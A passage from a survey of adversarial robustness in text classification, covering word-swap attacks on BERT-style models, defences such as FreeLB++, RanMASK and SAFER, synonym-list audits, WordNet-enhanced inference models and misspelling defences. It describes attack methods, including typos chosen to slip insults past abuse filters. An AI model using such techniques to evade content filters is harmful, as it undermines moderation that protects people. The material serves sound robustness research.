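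The lists differ in quality as well as content, though. Plain GloVe vectors put "cheaper" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive", so a defender who trains on a list built from them teaches the model to treat some opposites as synonyms. Part of the drop may come from using a poor list rather than a different one. A test with two lists of similar quality could separate the two causes.

A defender could also merge every list it can find, but SAFER lost clean accuracy with very large word sets, which suggests that covering every possible attacker this way would substantially reduce accuracy on unaltered text.

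### FreeLB++ and RanMASK, two defences without a list

The best score under TextFooler on AG News was 51.5%, from a training method that uses no synonym list. FreeLB++ works on the word vectors inside the model. For a training text with vectors X and label y, it looks for a shift δ that makes the model's loss L as large as possible, and then trains the model on the shifted vectors. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average over all texts of

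max L(f_θ(X + δ), y), over all shifts δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Each step in the search for δ moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest. FreeLB, the 2020 method that FreeLB++ builds on, keeps δ shorter than a small limit ε, typically 0.01. Li and colleagues removed the limit and took 30 steps on AG News, which lets δ grow much longer. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 51.5%. Accuracy on unaltered text was 95.1%, slightly above undefended BERT's 94.5%.

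Removing the limit from PGD-K, an older method of the same kind, similarly raised accuracy from 21.8% to 45.2%. Taking more than 30 steps made FreeLB++ worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the shifted vectors then no longer resemble the original text. The attacker's choice of list matters less because the shifts don't have to correspond to any real word, but FreeLB++ gives no certificate.

RanMASK, which Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, gives a certified guarantee of robustness. It hides a random share of the words, has the classifier label what remains, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If an attacker has changed only a few words, many of the copies hide all the changed words.

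Suppose a text has h words, k of them stay visible in each copy, and the attacker changes d. The chance that at least one changed word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attack can lower a label's share of the vote by at most βΔ. Here β is the label's share among those copies of the original text that show at least one of the attacked positions. If p is the label's share over all copies, the label is safe as long as

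p − βΔ > 0.5.

An average AG News item has 44 words. With 90% of them hidden, four stay visible. If the attacker changes five words, Δ is 0.394. With p and β both at 0.9, the label keeps at least 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.394 = 0.545 of the vote, so the text is certified. With six changed words, the guaranteed share is 0.489, which is below half, so the text is not certified.

Zeng and colleagues estimate β from randomly chosen positions and find that it is almost equal to p. A real attacker would choose the positions that matter most, where β could be higher. In the five-word example, the worst possible β of 1 would leave 0.506, which only just passes. Other certificates computed this way might fail.

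When RanMASK hid 90% of the words, it certified more than half of the AG News items against any change to five words, including misspellings. Its accuracy on unaltered news was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when it hid 40%. RanMASK did worse on the film reviews in SST-2, where it had to hide at least 70% of the text to certify half of the sentences against changes to two words. Hiding that much lowered its accuracy on unaltered sentences from about 92% to 83%. With 90% hidden, accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing, because the mask usually covers the few words that express an opinion.

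### Longer reviews, BERT-Attack and the effect of voting

FreeLB++ does not lead in every benchmark setting. The next table shows accuracy under attack when SAFER, DNE and ASCC all use the GloVe list.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
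| DNE | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

On AG News under BERT-Attack, RanMASK scored almost eight points higher than FreeLB++. The original FreeLB, at 43.9%, also scored slightly higher than FreeLB++, so the longer search for δ in FreeLB++ did not help against an attacker that takes its words from BERT.

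On IMDB, SAFER did very well against attackers that didn't use its synonym list. It raised accuracy under TextFooler by 29 points and came within two points of FreeLB++ under BERT-Attack. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that a synonym list helps against such attackers. But SAFER also averages the model's scores over 16 randomly altered copies of each review, which dilutes the effect of any one swapped word. Some of the gain may come from this averaging, and the benchmark doesn't separate its effect from that of the list.

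How a defence combines the classifier's outputs for its copies of a text matters more than the synonym list. In the table above, SAFER and RanMASK average the classifier's scores. When Li and colleagues had the copies vote instead, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. The accuracy of a RanMASK version that hides only 5% of the words, about two per news item, rose from 21.5% to 68.6%.

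Hiding two words out of 44 removes few of an attacker's changes, so most of that jump must have another cause. TextFooler relies on small drops in the model's confidence. When nearly all copies vote the same way, a single swap changes nothing the attacker can see, and the search stalls. Zeng and colleagues expect SAFER's robustness to fall significantly against an attack that changes several words at a time. Both teams recommend averaging the scores when comparing defences. A figure like 78.6% is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who needs only the final label.

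### How many of the listed words are synonyms

In a 2022 paper revised in 2023, Chiang and Lee audited 26,600 word substitutions that PWWS had made in 4,140 AG News items to fool a BERT classifier. For each substitution, they used the NLTK language toolkit to identify the original word's WordNet sense in its sentence, then checked whether the replacement belonged to that sense.

Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense in which the original word was used. Another 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense of the word, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". In one news item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist's analysis of a poisoned politician's blood became an analysis of his "lineage". About 3.8% of the replacements were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense, and most of those made the sentence ungrammatical.

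For attacks that don't use WordNet, Chiang and Lee examined the candidate replacement words. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and collected 30 candidates for each from three sources. The table shows the average number of the 30 in each category.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
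|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

A counter-fitted list of 30 words contains about 1.2 WordNet synonyms for any sense of the original word. In a report on private spaceflight, TextFooler changed "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb".

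Shorter lists like SEM's probably contain a larger share of synonyms, but a tighter distance limit removes only some kinds of error. Chiang and Lee measured how well the similarity of two word vectors separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.980 for antonyms and at least 0.900 for random words, but only 0.627 for synonyms of the wrong sense. The score was 0.433 for other forms of the same word, because these are even closer to the original than its synonyms are.

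Comparing whole sentences didn't help catch wrong swaps either. Chiang and Lee found that the sentence encoder gave about the same similarity to the original whether they replaced words with antonyms or synonyms. The benchmark's minimum similarity of 0.84 relies on the same encoder, so it can't have kept out many wrong swaps.

### Two weak points in the audit

Chiang and Lee labelled the senses automatically. WordNet splits many words into senses that differ only slightly, and programs often choose the wrong one. Such mistakes can cause good swaps to be counted as bad, or bad swaps as good, so 20.2% is a rough figure.

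The audit's other weak point is its use of WordNet as the standard. WordNet puts "costly" in a separate set from "expensive" and marks the two sets as similar. Under the audit's rules, replacing "expensive" with "costly" would count under "everything else". The 27.22 figure therefore includes some acceptable words, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge how many. They argue that a word outside WordNet's set is unlikely to preserve the meaning and point to the sample lists in their appendix, many of which are bad.

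WordNet can also include synonyms that don't fit the sentence. "Commend" has the right sense in "I highly recommend it", but few reviewers would write "I highly commend it". *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) argues more generally that a good substitute has to fit the whole sentence, and that a synonym from a thesaurus may not be enough.

The audit has not changed everyone's practice. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), which introduces a word-swap attack on large language models, still describes counter-fitted neighbours as "previously vetted" synonyms. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) replaces random words with WordNet synonyms as a robustness test, on the assumption that this largely preserves meaning. If many of the swaps use the wrong sense of a word, some of the answers counted as errors in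 such tests are correct for the changed text.

### What readers make of the altered texts

Human readers can settle some questions that WordNet can't. The inventors of the attacks ran their own studies with human readers, and the results were fairly reassuring. Jin and colleagues found that people's labels for texts altered by TextFooler matched the original labels for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs in an inference task. When Li and colleagues introduced BERT-Attack in 2020, their judges correctly labelled 85% of the altered film reviews but only 70% of the inference pairs.

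Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that people call two long texts "similar" whenever only a few words differ, so the researchers asked people instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one review, a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

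In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people single-word substitutions, first as word pairs alone and then within an 11-word stretch of text. Ten people rated each pair from 1 to 7 on whether the substitution kept the meaning. In a trial run, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" kept the meaning, so the researchers had to rewrite the instructions.

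The largest of these studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), with 378 participants, nine attacks and more than 3,000 texts. The participants labelled short reviews as positive or negative. The table compares the two studies on the four attacks they share.

| Attack | Meaning kept, word pair alone (1–7) | Meaning kept, in context (1–7) | Readers still gave the original label |
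|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 71.1% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 55.4% |

The PWWS row supports the audit without relying on NLTK. People rate its word pairs about as highly as TextFooler's when they see the words alone, but the rating falls by more than a point when they also see the surrounding text. One would expect this drop if WordNet supplies real synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

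Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning. They count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they treat the swaps as independent. In context, 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), so a text with three swaps would be valid with a probability of 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Swaps in one text aren't independent, but they argue that assuming independence overestimates the share of valid attacks.

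The criterion is also stricter than the usual definition of an adversarial text, which requires only that a person would still give the original answer. TextFooler does well by that definition. Readers gave its altered reviews the right label 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly lower than the 88.8% for unaltered reviews. The 2019 SEM paper's genetic attack, which can follow chains of synonyms, had the highest score of the attacks, at 87.5%. Across all nine attacks, readers gave the right label 71.9% of the time.

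These texts had at most 50 words and came only from reviews, where a clumsy synonym often leaves the opinion clear. Bad synonyms do more harm in tasks that compare two sentences. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people judged whether two questions were duplicates, and their accuracy on TextFooler's altered pairs was only 71.5%, mostly because of bad synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

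Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that people suspected a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the originals. Such suspicion matters when an attacker's text has to convince a person, as with fake news, but much less when it only has to get past a filter.

### Attacks that remain after the bad swaps are gone

The attacks succeed far less often with better swaps. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity for words and sentences until people agreed that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. The success rate was under 20%, compared with over 80% for the original TextFooler. This modified attack is the TF-adj in Yoo and colleagues' tests of detectors. Hauser and colleagues tried somewhat looser limits and found success rates of 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

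Some of the remaining attacks are real failures of the model. One only made "film" plural in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. Chiang and Lee add that many of TF-adj's swaps are wrong verb forms that the grammar checker misses. When they corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per news item, the checker reported 0.97 errors.

People can also find effective word swaps without a list. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 43 recruits tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing words in IMDB reviews. Many of their texts succeeded while keeping the original sentiment, and they needed about 11 queries per text, compared with 140,000 for one automated attack.

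Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed these texts in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*. On average, a word the recruits chose was about 1.8 times rarer than the one it replaced, compared with 12 times for TextFooler, so a detector that looks for rare words would find their swaps harder to catch. The old and new words were an average distance of 0.47 apart in counter-fitted vectors. SAFER's synonym sets include only words within 0.2, so its certificates would not cover a typical swap by a person.

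### Models that ignore real changes of meaning

Wrong entries in a synonym list make attacks look stronger than they are and can also harm a defence. A model trained on a list that pairs "recommend" with "urge" learns to ignore a difference in meaning that sometimes changes the right answer.

RanMASK doesn't use a synonym list, so it has no bad entries, but its certificates cover every possible change. If it certifies a film review against any change to two words, the label must stay the same even when someone replaces "good" with "bad".

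Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured this over-invariance in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They call a text "obstinate" if a small change has altered the correct answer but not the model's answer. For example, BERT still labelled two questions as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence, after one was changed to ask about the "sameness" of analog and digital systems instead of their "difference".

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on texts with random synonym substitutions, as SAFER does, and then attacked the models in two ways. One attack swapped in synonyms to change the model's answer. The other replaced one word with a WordNet antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. The tasks were natural language inference and spotting duplicate questions, where an antonym usually changes the correct answer. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. A2T is a form of ordinary adversarial training,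 which uses texts from actual attacks.

| Model and task | Synonyms, normal training | Synonyms, SAFER | Antonyms, normal training | Antonyms, A2T | Antonyms, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, inference | 36.6% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, inference | 30.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| BERT, duplicates | 21.2% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa, duplicates | 18.9% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% |

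SAFER training cut the success of synonym attacks by more than two-thirds in every case, but raised the success of antonym attacks by 5 to 11 points. Clean accuracy barely changed, except for a drop of about 1.6 points for RoBERTa on inference. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy and synonym attacks would therefore probably miss the increased vulnerability to antonym attacks.

The effect is smaller and less general than the paper's abstract suggests. Normally trained models already kept the same prediction after about half of the antonym swaps, although some of those swaps didn't change the correct answer. A2T, which gave less protection against synonyms than SAFER, raised the success rate of antonym attacks by at most two points and lowered it by almost nine for BERT on duplicate questions. Chen and colleagues also added or removed negations, such as changing "I can do it" to "I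 can't do it". SAFER training made models worse at detecting these changes in duplicate questions but had no significant effect in inference.

They also didn't compare a clean list with a faulty one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from wrong entries. They describe their synonyms as neighbours among GloVe vectors. If they used the plain vectors, the list would have contained some antonyms, and training on it would make a model less sensitive to them.

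Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of list. For each training text x, it makes a copy s with synonyms and a copy a with an antonym, and adds a penalty in proportion to

max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)),

where d is the distance between two texts inside the model and m is a margin. The penalty disappears once the antonym copy lies further from the original than the synonym copy does, by at least m. For BERT on inference, antonym attacks then succeeded 34.3% of the time instead of 57.5%, and synonym attacks 25.7% instead of 36.6%. Protection against synonyms was therefore much weaker than with SAFER. The antonyms in training and in the test both came from WordNet, so the 34.3% may be too optimistic for opposites that WordNet doesn't list.

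## WordNet relations inside the model: natural language inference

A model can also use WordNet to tell related words apart. Most work on this concerns natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails or contradicts another (the hypothesis). The answer is "neutral" if it does neither.

In natural language inference, a single word often decides the answer. "A man is driving the car" entails "A man is driving the vehicle", because "vehicle" is a broader term than "car". The reverse is neutral, since the vehicle might be a lorry. Replacing "wet" with "dry" usually produces a contradiction. Giving several words the same code, as SEM does, would hide such differences.

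Words with the same parent term can also indicate a contradiction. SNLI, a training set of 570,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions, treats both sentences in a pair as descriptions of the same event, so "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi", although a president can visit both states.

### A test set made by changing one word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise. For example, changing "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar" produced a contradiction, and changing "A little girl is very sad" to "A little girl is very unhappy" produced an entailment.

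The replacements came mostly from websites for learners of English, with some antonyms from WordNet. Every replacement word already occurred in SNLI's training data, so a model couldn't fail merely because it hadn't seen the word. A filter removed unlikely word pairs, such as "Michael Syria" in place of "Michael Jordan", and three people checked each remaining example. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on the ordinary SNLI test.

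These examples test whether a model detects changes in meaning. Most of the changes are meant to alter the meaning, unlike the usual adversarial perturbations. The next table shows accuracy for four models trained on SNLI and for a simple program that looks up the two differing words in WordNet and answers based on their relation.

| System | SNLI test | Glockner test |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
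| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM plus WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet lookup | – | 85.8% |

The three models without WordNet lost 22 to 33 points. ESIM had mostly learned particular word pairs. It correctly classified 98.5% of examples whose word pair had appeared in at least 100 training contradictions, but only 40.2% of those whose pair had appeared in none. Decomposable Attention did worse when the contradicting words had more similar vectors, scoring 46.2% when the vectors were moderately similar and 20.2% when they were nearly identical.

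But the test set is very lopsided. Of its 8,193 examples, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and only 47 are neutral. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any system in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues warn against using it as a main test. KIM's 18-point lead over ESIM is still informative, because both models were trained on the same, roughly balanced SNLI data. But part of the lead could come from KIM answering "contradiction" more often. KIM did worse than ESIM on synonyms, at 92.1% against 99.7%.

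### How KIM uses five relations

Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, built KIM, the Knowledge-based Inference Model, by adding WordNet to ESIM. For each pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word, KIM looks up five numbers:

| Relation | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 1 if both words share a synonym set | felicitous, good: 1 |
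| Antonym | 1 if WordNet lists them as opposites | wet, dry: 1 |
| Second word is broader | 1 − n/8, where n is the number of steps between them | dog, canid: 0.875 |
| Second word is narrower | the same value in the other direction | canid, dog: 0.875 |
| Same parent | 1 if they share a direct broader term but no synonym set | dog, wolf: 1 |

All other values are 0. The five numbers form a vector r, which enters the model in three places.

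1. **Attention.** KIM first turns each word into a vector that reflects its sentence. It then scores how relevant each hypothesis word is to each premise word, and adds a bonus λ if WordNet lists any of the five relations between them.
2. **Comparison.** For each premise word, KIM averages the hypothesis vectors, giving more weight to words with higher scores. It compares the premise word with this average and adds the relation numbers, averaged with the same weights. It does the same for each hypothesis word.
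3. **Final summary.** A second network combines the comparisons. When KIM condenses the result into one vector for classification, the WordNet numbers help determine how much each word counts.

The bonus is the same for synonyms and antonyms, so it only helps the model find words worth comparing. The model uses the type of relation at the comparison step, where it has to learn the link between antonyms and contradiction from its training examples because no rule specifies it.

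### "Wheat" and "corn" in the attention formula

In one SNLI example, the premise describes a person standing in a wheat field, and the hypothesis puts the person in a corn field. ESIM predicted "entailment". KIM correctly predicted "contradiction", helped by WordNet, which lists "wheat" and "corn" under the same parent, "cereal".

The attention score for premise word i and hypothesis word j is

eᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ + λ × 1(rᵢⱼ),

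where aᵢ and bⱼ are the words' vectors and 1(rᵢⱼ) is 1 if any of the five relation numbers is above zero. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).

Suppose, with invented scores, that "wheat" can match only three hypothesis words and WordNet relates it only to "corn".

| Hypothesis word | Score before the bonus | Weight, no bonus | Weight, λ = 0.2 | Weight, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
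| corn | 1.0 | 30.7% | 35.1% | 54.7% |
| field | 1.5 | 50.6% | 47.4% | 33.1% |
| person | 0.5 | 18.6% | 17.4% | 12.2% |

With λ = 1, the score for "corn" rises from 1.0 to 2.0, so "corn" becomes the main match for "wheat". The comparison step then receives a same-parent value of 0.547 and zeros for the other four relations.

Chen and colleagues found that λ = 0.2 worked best with all the training data, and at that value the bonus hardly changes the attention weights. The comparison step would receive a same-parent value of 0.307 even without the bonus. This fits their experiments, in which WordNet helped significantly at the comparison step regardless of the amount of training data, but helped in attention only when data were scarce. With 0.8% of the data, about 4,000 examples, the best λ was 20, and the three uses of WordNet together raised SNLI accuracy from 62.4% to 72.6%. With all the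 data, they raised it only from 88.0% to 88.6%.

### Missing pairs and missed relations

If WordNet lists none of the five relations for a pair of words, r contains only zeros. The pair gets no bonus and adds nothing to the relation numbers at the comparison step, so the model relies on its training, much as ESIM does. KIM also can't distinguish an unrelated pair from one that WordNet's editors never connected.

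*Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with "sun-lit" and "moon-lit", a pair missing from WordNet, that BERT got right but KIM did not. KIM also failed when "South Korean" became "North Korean". WordNet does relate "north" and "south", but KIM's attention gave those words too little weight.

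On swaps between planets, such as "Mars" for "Venus", the simple WordNet lookup scored 100%, while KIM scored 5%. A likely reason is that WordNet records Mars as an instance of a planet rather than a kind of planet, and KIM's five relations leave out instances. Chen and colleagues tried ten more relations, including instances, but saw no improvement on their development data. SNLI rarely mentions planets, so errors on them would hardly have affected that result.

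### One relation for each attention head

Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, wanted a method that would work in any model with attention. Transformers such as BERT calculate attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. Li and Sethy assign one of the same five relations to each of five heads. Head i then calculates

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + bBᵢ) V.

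Q and K hold the vectors the head uses to score word pairs, d is their length, and V holds the vectors it averages. Bᵢ is a table with a 1 for each pair of words that has the head's relation and a 0 for every other pair. This adds no trainable parameters.

Li and Sethy set b to 10 for their two smaller models, which multiplies a related word's weight relative to unrelated words by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the wheat example, the same-parent head would give "corn" more than 99.9% of its attention, while the relation would not affect the antonym head. Later layers can therefore distinguish types of relation by which head responds.

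The Glockner set was the only robustness test, and no attacker searched for words that would fool the modified models. All the models in the next table were trained on SNLI.

| Model | SNLI test, without WordNet | SNLI test, with WordNet | Glockner test, without | Glockner test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for the two sentences | 87.4% | 88.5% | 48.2% | 81.3% |
| Small transformer | 82.2% | 82.5% | 41.4% | 58.0% |
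| BERT | 90.5% | 90.1% | 91.1% | 94.1% |

The first row compares networks with different numbers of layers. With the same number of layers, the gain was 25 points (from 54.1% to 79.4%) instead of 33. BERT gained three points and matched the human estimate. But when BERT also trained on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, adding WordNet raised its score only from 93.2% to 93.9%.

A model has to learn to use the relations during training. Adding them to a model trained without them raised its accuracy on the Glockner test set only from 48.2% to 51.0%. Removing them from a model trained with them lowered its accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test from 88.5% to 79.6%. That model depended on WordNet, and an attacker might exploit this by misspelling words so that the lookup fails.

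### AdvEntuRe: WordNet as a source of training examples

*AdvEntuRe* (Kang, Khot and colleagues, 2018) uses knowledge bases to generate extra training pairs, without changing the model's design. Replacing a word with a synonym or broader term from WordNet gives a pair labelled "entailment", and replacing it with an antonym gives one labelled "contradiction". Other rules come from the paraphrase database PPDB and from SICK, a smaller inference dataset, and one handwritten rule adds "not".

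Pairs that differ by one word may be too easy, so AdvEntuRe also combines rules with existing examples. For example, "A man is playing soccer" entails "A man is playing a game". A rule changes the second sentence to "A person is playing a game", which the first sentence must also entail. Some combinations have no certain answer. A premise that contradicts "A man is sleeping", for instance, may or may not contradict "A person is sleeping".

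The rules helped mainly when training data were scarce. With 1% of SNLI, they raised the accuracy of Decomposable Attention from 57.7% to 60.5%. With all of SNLI, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.4%. On the full SciTail dataset, which has 27,000 examples based on science exams, accuracy rose from 74.3% to about 79%. The "not" rule raised accuracy on 201 SNLI test examples with negation from 76.6% to 82.7%, a difference of about 12 examples. These are ordinary test scores, so they are only indirect evidence that the rules defend against attacks.

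The rules ignore context. One rule changed "catches some air", said of a dirt bike rider, to "catches some atmosphere" and labelled the pair "entailment". Negation also reverses the effect of substituting a broader term. "He is not driving a car" doesn't entail "He is not driving a vehicle", but a rule that only looks up words would label the pair "entailment". Kang and colleagues left context-aware rules to future work.

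### Pretrained models without a knowledge base

Pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text closed most of the gap within about a year. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reports Glockner scores of 92.2% for the smaller BERT, 94.2% for the larger one and 94.8% for MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several tasks. All three beat KIM's 83.5% without using WordNet. Chien and Kalita trained their models on MultiNLI rather than SNLI, but Li and Sethy's BERT scored 91.1% after training on the same data as KIM.

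WordNet might still have corrected some of BERT's errors. On a separate test of antonyms, Li, Liu and colleagues found that BERT got 56.1% right and KIM 49.1%, while at least one of them was right on 65.2%. But at least one of BERT and plain ESIM was right on 61.6%, so much of that gain comes from having a second model, even one without WordNet. A real system would also need a way to tell which model was right.

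The evidence on recent models comes from other tests. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) tested 17 large language models on pairs of dictionary definitions. The models had to identify the relation between the two definitions in each order, and an answer counted only if both orders were right. No model's average F1 score exceeded 0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model when given no worked examples, scored 0.72 on antonyms, 0.72 on broader terms and 0.01 on wholes and their parts.

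This result is less damaging for inference than the average suggests. Part-whole relations were among the ten that did not help KIM, and the models had to answer with a single digit and no reasoning. The errors of direction are more relevant. When a model got only one order of a broader and a narrower term right, it gave the same answer for both orders about 70% of the time. In inference, a model that makes this error could treat "vehicle" as entailing "car".

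Models may also get the direction right by relying on word frequency rather than meaning. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) links correct answers to a frequency pattern in the data. In one dataset, the hypothesis contained the broader word of a pair in 92 entailment examples and the narrower word in 65. In the non-entailment examples, the counts were 56 and 101. Broader words are often more common, so a model could do fairly well by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis uses the more common word.

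*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on inference examples with all the nouns deleted. On MultiNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance, Grok 4.7 kept 43%, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72%. The newer models seem to rely more on the nouns in MultiNLI, but they could still answer many questions without them. The order was reversed on RTE, another inference dataset, where RoBERTa kept only 19% and GPT-4o kept 48%.

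Outside knowledge can still help weaker language models. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) sorted word relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, into groups such as "broader or equivalent" and "opposite". They prompted six small models with each group separately, and a decision tree chose the final label from the answers. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 63.1% to 74.7% for Llama 3.1, but the stronger Phi-3 Medium's gain, from 87.4% to 87.8%, was not significant.

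Some of Llama's gain may come from the decision tree, which learned from labelled examples that the plain model never received. On SICK, a simple majority vote over the same answers did no better than the plain model. On harder diagnostic examples, listing the direct ConceptNet relations in the prompt changed Llama 3.2's accuracy from 60.0% to 59.8%.

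## Misspellings and disguised words: dictionaries, typo clusters and variant lists

The simplest defense against misspellings is to run a spelling corrector on the text before the lookup or classifier. A basic corrector replaces any string that isn't in its dictionary with a similarly spelled word that is.

An attacker can get past a dictionary-based spelling corrector with a typo that is itself a word. Dropping one letter turns "dumb" into "dub" and "garbage" into "garage". The dictionary contains both results, so the corrector leaves them unchanged, and a filter for abusive comments never receives the insult. Other typos are ambiguous. "Aut" is one letter away from both "at" and "aunt", and a corrector that picks the wrong one adds an error. Better correctors use the surrounding words to choose, but an attacker can keep trying typos until the corrector chooses the wrong word.

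### A network that recognises misspelled words

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser is a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. Swapping inner letters, as in "beuatiful" for "beautiful", therefore doesn't change the input.

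For a word outside the vocabulary, the network's output is "unknown". The team compared three back-off rules for such words:

- pass the word on as written;
- replace it with "a", a neutral word that is about equally common in positive and negative reviews;
- use the output of a second recogniser, trained on more reviews and with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

They tested the rules on sentences from film reviews. The attack tried every single-letter edit inside the longer words until the label changed. To make a second edit, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched again. The table also includes After the Deadline, the best free spelling corrector the team could find. Sensitivity is the number of distinct outputs an attacker can produce per 100 typos.

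| Defence for BERT | Words wrongly recognised | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass on | 10.2% | 30.3 | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second network | 6.9% | 14.7 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3 | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

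The second network recognised the most words, but the neutral word gave the best protection. BERT splits unfamiliar strings, so each typo the recogniser passes on is a new input and another chance for the attacker. Replacing every unknown string with "a" removes most of those chances. By comparison, adversarial training only raised accuracy after one edit from 45.8% to 47.0%.

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word lowers accuracy when names matter. On 200 pairs from a paraphrase test, it reduced accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% because it overwrote some correctly spelled names. Passing unknown words on unchanged kept clean accuracy at 89%, and accuracy was still 84.5% after one edit, so the best rule depends on the task.

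### Robust Encodings: one code for a word and its typos

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) limits the attacker's options much further. Its method, RobEn, gives a word and its possible typos the same code where possible, much as SEM does with synonyms. The classifier is an ordinary BERT trained on the encoded text.

The attacker in their tests may make one edit to each word, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two adjacent letters, but the first and last letters must stay in place. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions, and the average film-review sentence has about 10⁹⁷. If the attacker could alter only two words per sentence, as in the 2019 tests, the average would be 5 million.

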